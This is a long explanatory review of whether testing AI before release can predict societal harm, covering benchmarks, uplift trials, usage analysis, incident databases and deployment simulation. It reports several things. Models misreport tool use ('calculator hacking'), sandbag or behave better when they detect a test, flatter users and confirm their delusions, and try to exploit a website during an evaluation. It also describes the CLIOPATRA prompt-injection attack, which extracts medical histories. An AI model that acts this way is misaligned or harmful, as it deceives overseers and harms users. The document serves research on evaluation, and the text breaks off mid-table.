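# Whether testing AI before release can predict harm to society

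## What tests before release measure, and what harm to society depends on

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or a product that contains one, before its release. Developers use the results to decide whether to release it and with which safeguards. Whether such tests can also predict harm to society is disputed. Critics hold that the harm depends on who uses a model, for what purpose, and what they do with its answers, which nobody can observe until millions of people are using it. Defenders answer that developers can forecast much of the harm, especially once they know how people used earlier models. The International AI Safety Report, a survey by more than a hundred experts, calls the difference between test results and behaviour in the world the evaluation gap. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, agreement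 is growing across countries that this gap needs closing.

### Tests and field data

Before release, developers can run benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled studies with people. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses, so that results are comparable across models and over time. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares a benchmark to an exam that a student takes in class. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get around a model's safeguards. In a controlled study, researchers give the model to volunteers under set conditions and compare how they perform. The study is called an uplift study if it compares people who do a task with AI help to people who do it without.

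Field data is evidence from real use after release. It includes incident databases, which are public collections of reported cases where an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. It also includes usage studies, which analyse large samples of real conversations, using tools such as Anthropic's Clio, to show what people use a model for. Other sources are developers' own monitoring and outcome studies, which follow what happened to users afterwards.

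The misbehaviour rate is how often a model gives an output or takes an action that its developer counts as wrong, whether or not it harms anyone. Societal harm is damage to people or institutions from real use of a system, including effects that appear only when many people use it.

### What developers test

*Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) describes the practice of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to the paper, a safety evaluation measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be. The test prompts include requests for harmful material and innocent requests that carry a risk, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. For each prompt, Anthropic asks, "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" The answers across a set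 of prompts give a misbehaviour rate. Anthropic acknowledges that the results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. When it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built.

Developers report on their models' social effects in less detail than outsiders do. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by third parties. It scored each topic from 0, for no reported evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to make sense of the result. The seven topics were bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Developers' reports averaged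 0.77, and third parties' evaluations averaged 2.64. Sensitive content received the most consistent attention, while only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned moderation labour. Reporting on bias and on environmental cost had declined over time. One interviewee at a company said that evaluations often run only if they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator.

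The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 probably overstates the difference in effort. The researchers found the third-party sources by searching for evaluations of these topics, while a release report scores zero on every topic it omits. They also measured only what developers report, and developers may test more than they report. Finally, the researchers excluded evaluations of dangers such as biological weapons.

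Some unpublished testing already uses field data. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those working in industry did not use published benchmarks for their own safety decisions and relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback. Five interviews are too few to establish what the industry does, but they suggest that developers may know more about their models' safety than can be learned from published scores.

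### From misbehaviour to harm

A misbehaviour rate is one term in a longer product. For harms that arise in particular conversations, a simple model is:

**Expected harm = the sum, over all uses, of N × s × m × p × v**

N is the total number of conversations, and s is the share of them in a given use, such as medical questions. The misbehaviour rate in that use is m, the chance that a misbehaviour leads to harm is p, and the severity of that harm is v. Different kinds of evidence help estimate each factor.

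| Factor | Evidence that measures it | Available before release? |
|---|---|---|
| N, number of conversations | Developer's usage records | Only as a projection |
| s, share in each use | Usage studies | Only as a projection |
| m, misbehaviour rate | Benchmarks, red-teaming | Yes, for the prompts in the test |
| p, chance that misbehaviour leads to harm | Controlled studies with people, outcome studies | In part |
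| v, severity | Outcome studies, incident reports, expert judgement | In part |

Developers can bring test prompts closer to real use by taking real conversations from an earlier model and replaying them with the unreleased one, a method called deployment simulation.

An example with invented figures shows why m alone can mislead. Suppose people hold 100 million conversations with a model, and 1% of them, or 1 million, are medical. If 0.2% of the medical conversations contain a bad answer, there are 2,000 bad answers, and if one bad answer in a hundred leads to harm, 20 people are harmed. The developer then releases a better model that gives bad answers in only 0.1% of medical conversations. People hear that it is good with symptoms, and medical use rises tenfold, to 10 million conversations. There are now 10,000 bad answers and 100 people harmed, five times as many as before, even though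 the test score improved.

The test in this example measured m correctly both times. But the factors are not independent, because a model that does better on tests may attract more use, and riskier use, than the one before. The calculation also counts gross harm. Some of the 100 would also have been harmed if they had used a search engine or had no advice, and many other people may have received help they would not otherwise have had. Judging the model's net effect therefore requires comparing these outcomes with what would have happened without it.

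### What safety benchmarks leave out

The widest survey of how benchmarks treat these factors is *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 210 benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) test only for risks that their makers had defined beforehand, 33 search for new forms of known risks, and two look for wholly unforeseen behaviour. About 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. About two thirds test single exchanges rather than conversations. The counts come from hand coding, and the reviewers treat them as indications of a trend.

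They also argue that a drop in a model's score need not mean a proportional drop in harm. A fall in toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 can be read as half the harm only if equal steps on the scale stand for equal amounts of something in the world. Thermometers have such a scale because physicists anchored it to fixed points such as the freezing point of water. Toxicity scores mostly have no such anchor. A model could halve its average score by dropping mild rudeness while its worst replies stayed the same. Even a perfectly calibrated score would measure only m, and the other four factors could still change.

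Yu and colleagues propose estimating exposure to harm by multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse harmful requests by how common such requests are in real conversations. They tried this on Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using frequencies from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, so it failed about twice as often on hate. Weighted by real frequency, the estimated exposure was about 1 query in 100,000 for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate, a sevenfold difference.

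They also extend the calculation to financial liability, with a formula much like the one above. Their example is copyright infringement by GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, on a medium-sized platform. They multiply a benchmark failure rate of 0.6% by the share of queries that try to trick the model (about 1%), the share of infringements that end in litigation (about 0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of about $31,600. The expected liability comes to roughly $10,000 a year. They describe this as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and platforms with a million daily users would face far more. Only the 0.6% is a test result, so the prediction also depends on records of how people and courts behave.

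A second case, on American teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health, shows how much the number of users can matter. In scenarios about suicide attempts, a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic each fell below the standard for a good response in 12.5% of cases. But Yu and colleagues estimated the potential harm from OpenAI's model at about 14 times that from Anthropic's, largely because they put OpenAI's share of these users at 59% and Anthropic's at 3%. These figures are estimates of exposure, and nobody has counted actual injuries.

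### When people use the model

Tests on a model alone can also mismeasure the factor they are meant to measure. The clearest evidence is a randomised trial by Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, which carries the publisher's news release, describes the design. The team recruited 1,298 people in the UK and used ten medical scenarios in all, ranging from a common cold to gallstones. Participants had to identify the condition and choose a course of action, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever it normally would, most often a search engine.

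| | Relevant condition identified | Correct action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group, and they were worse at naming the condition. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that search users named it correctly more than 40% of the time. Mahdi called the difference between the groups statistically meaningful.

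Much of the loss arose in the conversation. People gave their symptoms piecemeal or left out important ones, and some ignored a correct diagnosis when they got one. The model's advice also depended on how people worded their symptoms. Two volunteers described the same brain bleed to GPT-4o, both with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One reported the worst headache ever, with a sudden onset, and the model advised urgent care. The other reported a terrible headache, and the model suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room. A benchmark that gives the model a complete and orderly case description will miss these problems, because the relevant m is the rate on the messages people actually write.

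The chatbots date from late 2024, and newer ones may do better, but the evidence so far is thin. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) sent four scripted cases with vague opening messages to models available in July 2026. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. A short instruction to ask first reduced that number to zero. In one script, a diabetic who had skipped insulin began by reporting vomiting and guessing that it was food poisoning. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked this patient about chronic illness or medication. This was a small demonstration with no human participants. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that the rate at which models underrate the urgency of a case depends partly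 on how the test poses the question.

The Oxford trial tested chatbots that were already public, but a developer could get the same kind of result before release by giving volunteers an unreleased model and invented cases. The trial is therefore not evidence against all testing before release. NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *Study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that the researchers want tests with real users before deployment, similar to clinical trials for new medicines. Large studies are also feasible. For *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers offered 5,960 American adults on the Google Health app one of three chatbots to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment.

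Such studies still don't measure harm. The Oxford volunteers acted out a script, without the pain or fear that might make a real patient more or less careful, and the researchers recorded their choices, not their health. Right after the conversation, participants in the Google Health study reported how prepared they felt. Both kinds of result help estimate p, the chance that a bad answer leads to harm, but neither is enough to determine it.

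### Harm that does not add up by conversation

The formula leaves out some harms to society, such as job loss. If a model drafts every contract correctly, its misbehaviour rate in that use is zero, so the formula gives an expected harm of zero. But junior lawyers may lose their jobs because the drafts are good. How many lose them depends on employers, prices and the demand for contracts.

Tests before release can measure how often a model gives wrong answers, but the harm to society also depends on how many institutions rely on the same model. If a thousand hospitals use a thousand different systems, the faults happen on different days and neighbouring hospitals can help. If they all use the same model, one fault can reach every hospital in the same hour. The damage is then much greater, even if the expected number of wrong answers is the same, because the severity of each failure depends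 on how many others happen at the same time.

Researchers who catalogue evaluations separate effects on society from other effects. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, sorted more than 200 safety evaluations by whether they examined a model's outputs, people interacting with it, or society more broadly, and found that most examined only outputs. Reuel and colleagues did not score inequality, the concentration of authority or effects on labour markets, reasoning that these depend on how people deploy a model.

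### Two forms of the question

Whether tests can predict harm is therefore two questions. The stricter one is whether they can predict societal harm without field data from any model, past or present. A trial like the Oxford one can help, since it needs volunteers but no usage records. But someone must first guess that people will ask a chatbot about their symptoms, and how many will. Science News put the number of health questions to ChatGPT at more than 40 million a day in early 2026, which no trial could have revealed.

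The weaker form of the question is whether tests combined with field data from earlier models can predict a new model's harm before its release. A forecaster can take the number of conversations and the mix of uses from the previous model, and test the new one on the kinds of message people are known to send. The forecast will be wrong to the extent that people use the new model differently, as the patients in the invented example did when they brought it ten times as many medical questions.

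## The case for field data: incident databases and usage studies

A forecast based on last year's users fails when this year's users behave differently, which advocates of field data expect to happen often. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's first-order effects, such as an inaccurate or toxic answer, from its second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using it. In their view, the biggest weakness of benchmarks is that they omit how people interpret and act on answers.

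Benchmarks and red-teaming cover only the problems that testers think to look for, and nobody can list every use of a system in advance. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) add in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that a system can gain unexpected abilities when someone connects it to other tools. People also adapt to a system over weeks of use, so a single laboratory session may not show how they will treat it later. Some effects exist only at scale, as when most large employers screen CVs with the same biased program.

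The main proponents of field data cited here all leave some role for evidence gathered before release. Stein and colleagues write that such information "can not fully predict" a system's effects, which leaves room for partial prediction. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, call monitoring after release an "essential complement" to testing, which they still consider crucial. Schwartz and colleagues want more field testing, in which hundreds or thousands of volunteers use a system over days or weeks. A developer can do this before release. They come closest to dismissing evidence from before release when they discuss society as a whole, where they concede that even feedback from thousands of people does not automatically add up to conclusions about democracy, the economy or education.

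### How Clio works

Developers have records of what people ask their models, but reading them would invade users' privacy, and no team could read millions of messages a day. Anthropic built Clio to analyze these records with language models.

Clio uses a model to note details of each conversation, such as the topic, the task and the language. It converts each topic description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar descriptions, and a standard algorithm groups these into clusters. A model then reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and summary. Because there can be thousands of clusters, Clio arranges them in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to people who want help with a dark comedy.

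Clio's models are instructed to omit private information from both the facets and the summaries. Clio then discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final model deletes any summary that still contains private details. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private data reached the finished clusters.

To check Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations may be messier than artificial ones, so Clio could be less accurate on them. The team then ran Clio on one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. Building web and mobile applications was the largest category, at over 10%, but people also asked Claude to interpret dreams and run fantasy role-playing games.

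The most useful result for advocates of field data was the discovery of a spam network. Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts requested search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated, concluded that automated accounts were working together to produce spam, and banned them. Anthropic's safety evaluations usually check whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. The model would have passed that check every time, because the abuse was visible only across accounts.

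Clio covers conversations but not what people do afterwards. It identifies patterns, so it can miss a single catastrophic misuse, and it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. The published results also leave out business customers.

### What people use ChatGPT for

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to OpenAI's chatbot, which about 10% of the world's adults had adopted by July 2025. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the researchers sampled 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations. Language models sorted the messages by topic and purpose, and the researchers did not read them.

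Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Practical guidance, information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, classes 49% of messages as requests for information or advice, 40% as requests for a piece of work, and the remaining 11% as "expressing", which covers personal reflection and play.

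The study measures use, not harm. It can supply the share of conversations in each use, which is one factor in the formula for expected harm, but it does not record whether the answers were right or what people did with them. These shares also soon go out of date. The share of non-work messages rose by about 17 percentage points in little more than a year.

The sample also excludes several groups, including business and education accounts, logged-out users and everyone under 18, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The study therefore cannot help estimate teenagers' exposure to bad mental-health advice, which Yu and colleagues tried to measure. OpenAI has since extended the series to September 2026, but its *Signals individual data* (2026) still covers only individual accounts. The company publishes figures on organisations separately.

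The automatic sorting is least reliable for the messages that matter most to researchers studying harm. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan with the same main title, reports a precision of 0.35 for its "expressing" label, meaning that only about a third of the messages given that label belonged there. Emotional attachment to a chatbot would probably show up in this category, so a count based on the label could be badly wrong.

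### Looking for harm in conversations

Later studies search conversations for signs of harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that, with about 800 million weekly users, these shares amount to 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups.

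Such small shares are hard to measure, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It will flag 630 people correctly and 999 by mistake, so the estimate will be more than twice the true figure.

Even a perfect count of users with psychosis or suicidal thoughts would not measure how many people ChatGPT had harmed, because both were common before chatbots and the conversation may have helped some of these users.

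However, OpenAI used the findings to change its testing, adding emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models. It also reported how an update to GPT-5 performed in both tests and real use, which allows a rare comparison. The test figures below come from OpenAI's automated scores.

| Area | Undesired responses in tests, before and after | Fall in tests | Estimated fall in real use |
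|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests correctly predicted the direction of change in all three areas. In two, they showed a larger improvement than OpenAI estimated in actual use. This is unsurprising, because OpenAI chose hard cases for the tests and warns that error rates on these cases do not represent ordinary traffic. Both columns measure misbehaviour rather than its effects on users.

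*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring outcomes. The Anthropic-led team used Clio to look for "disempowerment" in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered if they come to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded disempowerment in the rest from none to severe. The stronger model's grades were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases.

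The most common severe problem was the potential to distort the user's picture of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In some, Claude told people that imagined plots against them were "CONFIRMED". About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 76,000 and 300,000 conversations daily, respectively. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%).

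The researchers also searched for signs that the potential harm had occurred. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, including cases where users had acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude endorsed. They found regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018%, including cases where users had sent a message that Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

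### Counting incidents

Editors of incident databases start from the harm and work back to the AI system. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the rules for one such database, run by a non-profit group. The editors admit a case if a public source describes a specific event, with actual harm or a near miss, in which an AI system played an important part. To judge the AI's part, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. If a fraudster clones a relative's voice and a bank clerk stops the transfer just in time, that is a near miss. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't qualify. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

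Editors file all reports of the same event under one incident number, so a second newspaper story or a later lawsuit does not create a new incident. If the same system causes a similar harm in a similar way, they can classify the new event as a variant. They use the term "issue" for a danger that has not yet led to an event.

The AI Incident Database held over 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared. By mid-November 2026, its incident numbers had reached 1828. Atherton (2026) counted 108 additions in the three months to January 2026 in *AI Incident Roundup*, and 148 in the roundup for May to July.

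Entries in incident databases establish that certain harms have happened, and often how. In one recent case, a ring in Taiwan allegedly used voice-changing software in romance scams against more than 20,000 people, who lost at least US$28 million. In another, AI agents attempted to exploit a research organisation's website during a safety evaluation run by a testing firm. Testers can turn such cases into new tests. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton argue on the AI Incident Database's blog that incident data become more valuable when people use them to prevent similar incidents.

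The totals are much less informative. The database counts the Taiwanese fraud as one incident, the same as a self-driving bus in Japan that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone. Its editors also depend on public sources, so it includes a deepfake of a well-known surgeon but may miss a private person's bad medical decision. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database also keeps updating its figures for past years.

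The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which collects cases automatically from the news, shows how much a count depends on the rules for what to include. In November 2026 it listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Its hazards include a forecast of job losses in Germany and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. One of its incidents is Claude's deletion of a professor's lecture notes, which he got back. The monitor is useful for finding cases, but its total doesn't measure the amount of harm.

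Neither total has a suitable denominator. In aviation, the model for the AI Incident Database, deaths can be divided by passenger miles, and the database cites an 81-fold fall in that rate since 1970. Without a similar figure for AI use, a rise in incidents could mean that systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share compares them with press coverage, not with use.

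### Who holds the data, and what caused the harm

Companies could supply the usage figures needed to calculate incident rates, but they control the records and choose what to publish. Stein and colleagues point out that these figures can reveal business opportunities to competitors, and that users expect privacy. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, there may be no central record. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, add that incident reporting has no common standards and that New York's new law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

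Wider access to usage data would help, but at some risk to users' privacy. In August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot that lets outside researchers study Claude's usage through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Testers hired for a privacy audit could not identify any users. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, got past the privacy filters on a local copy of Clio. They planted conversations that Clio grouped with a target's artificial medical chat, and hid instructions in them to reveal what the target's chat said. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the medical history from up to 65% of such chats. They think the audit did not rule out this kind of attack.

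Even complete records would not establish cause. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May, when Anthropic released new models. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any model. A different group of people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust Claude more.

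Stein and colleagues propose linking the sources. Governments would ask companies how much AI use occurs in each sector and region, then compare the answers with incident reports and economic statistics. A regulator that knew how many complaints of biased hiring there were and how many applications AI had screened could at least calculate a complaint rate. The linked data still would not fully establish whether AI caused the harm, because regions that adopt AI quickly differ from others in many ways.

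Advocates of field data also point to industries where monitoring has worked. The US Food and Drug Administration tracks the effects of medicines after approval and can add warnings or withdraw a drug. Investigations by transport safety boards have sharply cut deaths, though only in high-income countries. These are good precedents for collecting field data but weaker ones for relying on it alone, since drug companies must also run trials before they sell a medicine.

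### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, is a useful test of the argument because the company published what its checks had shown. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic in that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

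OpenAI had combined several changes in the update that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for thumbs-up ratings from users, who sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. Offline tests, run without live users, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which compared a small number of users' reactions to the update with reactions to the existing version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

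The facts fit better with a failure to test for a known risk than with a harm nobody could have foreseen. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its own rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but the release process had no test for it. The company began adding one after the rollback. Some facts do suggest the harm was hard to foresee. The changes interacted in a way that testing them one by one had not revealed, and people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, which made flattery more dangerous.

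The case also shows a limit of field data. The A/B test drew on real users but still favored the faulty update, because it measured whether they liked the answers. Sharma and colleagues later found the same problem at Anthropic, where users gave potentially disempowering conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. Full release exposed the fault within three days, but by then OpenAI's users already had the update.

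A sycophancy test could have shown OpenAI that the new version flattered people more than the old one. To predict the harm, the company would also have needed to know how many people were asking for personal advice and what they would do once ChatGPT agreed with them, but its account gives no figure for either.

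## The case that harm can be forecast before release

OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o within days of learning that the new one flattered people. Field data helped because the company could still act on it. Such data is far less useful when the first incident is a catastrophe that nobody can undo, such as an epidemic started by someone who learned from a model how to make a virus. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call testing especially important where "even a single failure can be catastrophic".

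For harms like these, developers have to rely on tests of whether the model could help cause the harm, instead of field data. They therefore need a forecast, but that need is no reason to think their forecasts are accurate.

### From threat to threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety plans that rely on testing models before release. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the procedure into four steps. Evaluators first list the ways in which a model could cause serious harm. For each one, they design proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that any model capable of the dangerous task should also be able to do. They then try to get the model to do the proxy tasks. If its performance reaches a certain level, called a capability threshold, the developer takes action, such as delaying release until it has dealt with the risk.

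The procedure treats a model's failure on the proxy tasks as evidence of safety, which is sound only under three assumptions. Evaluators must have thought of every serious threat. A model that fails the proxy tasks must also be unable to do the dangerous task another way. Finally, evaluators must have drawn out the model's full ability, including whatever a skilled attacker could add with extra training or tools.

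Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because evaluators can consult experts and test a non-public version of the model without safety training. The two researchers see no way at present to justify the assumptions for a model that causes harm on its own initiative, because it might find a way to cause harm that no human had considered, or deliberately do badly on the test.

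Developers also use tests to forecast what later models will be able to do. They look for precursor abilities, such as basic programming, which a model would probably need before it could write complicated code with a hidden back door. This works only if the precursor appears long enough before the dangerous ability for someone to stop development, and nobody can yet predict how long that gap will be.

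Barnett and Thiergart still want developers to run the tests, but they object to treating a model's failure on them as proof that it is safe. They propose that regulators require developers to publish and defend their assumptions, and halt development if the defence is inadequate.

A threshold test needs no usage records, so it is the best candidate for answering yes to the strict form of the question. But it predicts only part of what the formula for expected harm requires. For example, it may show that a model could help someone make a weapon, but not how many people will try.

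### An uplift study in a real laboratory

Models often beat experts on biology benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether models also help beginners do laboratory work. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory on tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the participants, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet.

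The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The AI group did better on four of the study's five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, with 68.8% succeeding with AI and 55.3% without. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

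So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help, though it is better evidence against an enormous benefit. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Both predictions were much too high, but the trial cannot rule out the roughly twofold advantage they imply.

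In tests at a computer, by contrast, access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). The two studies set different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that help with answering questions may not carry over to laboratory work. One reason Hong and colleagues offer is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. In their study, the models also often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

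A developer who inferred the danger from benchmark scores alone would probably have overestimated it for these users and these models. But the trial is itself a kind of forecast, made without waiting for anyone to misuse a model. Its drawback is that it took eight weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 before it ended. The researchers also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

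### Simulating a release

For more ordinary misbehaviour, developers can draw on records of how people used earlier models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. The researchers take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an existing model. They keep the conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
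2. The unreleased model writes the next reply. If a user had sent six messages about a tax return, the new model would see all six and answer the last.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. A grading model checks each reply against fixed definitions of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

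The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026 from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). The sample excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The 20 categories of misbehaviour ranged from hate and unsafe answers about self-harm to invented facts and lies about tool results.

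The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" test, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and covers only nine of the categories. Where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). The older test was correct in 7 of 13 (54%), about what chance would give. With smaller changes included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16. The simulation's advantage was greatest for large changes, but a developer does not know before release which changes will be large.

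The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of the three later models, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Part of this correlation is easy to achieve, because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in about 322 of every 100,000 replies and produced extremist content in fewer than 5. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast would also have put those two in the right order.

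For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than a "no change" forecast, which repeated the previous model's rates. It was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in 8 of those. Williams and colleagues attribute the average result partly to GPT-5.4 misbehaving about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories.

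The team registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main results come from the second set. The March forecasts did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin, so the main results overstate the evidence for forecasts finished before a release.

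The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The "no change" forecast of 11 was closer. The researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations, which let them separate the effect of the users from that of the simulated environment. They attribute the error mainly to the environment, which did not match the live system closely enough, and have since changed the part they suspect.

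Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence for the audit in step 3. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that the audit would have exposed it before that release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one, fairly common behaviour.

### Whether the model knows it is being tested

Simulation's second advantage over ordinary tests concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. Models can often tell, and a model that behaves better under test will make the results too reassuring. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and searched it for reasoning about how it was being overseen.

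| Source of the conversations | Copy calls it a test | Model says it is being tested | Model reasons about oversight |
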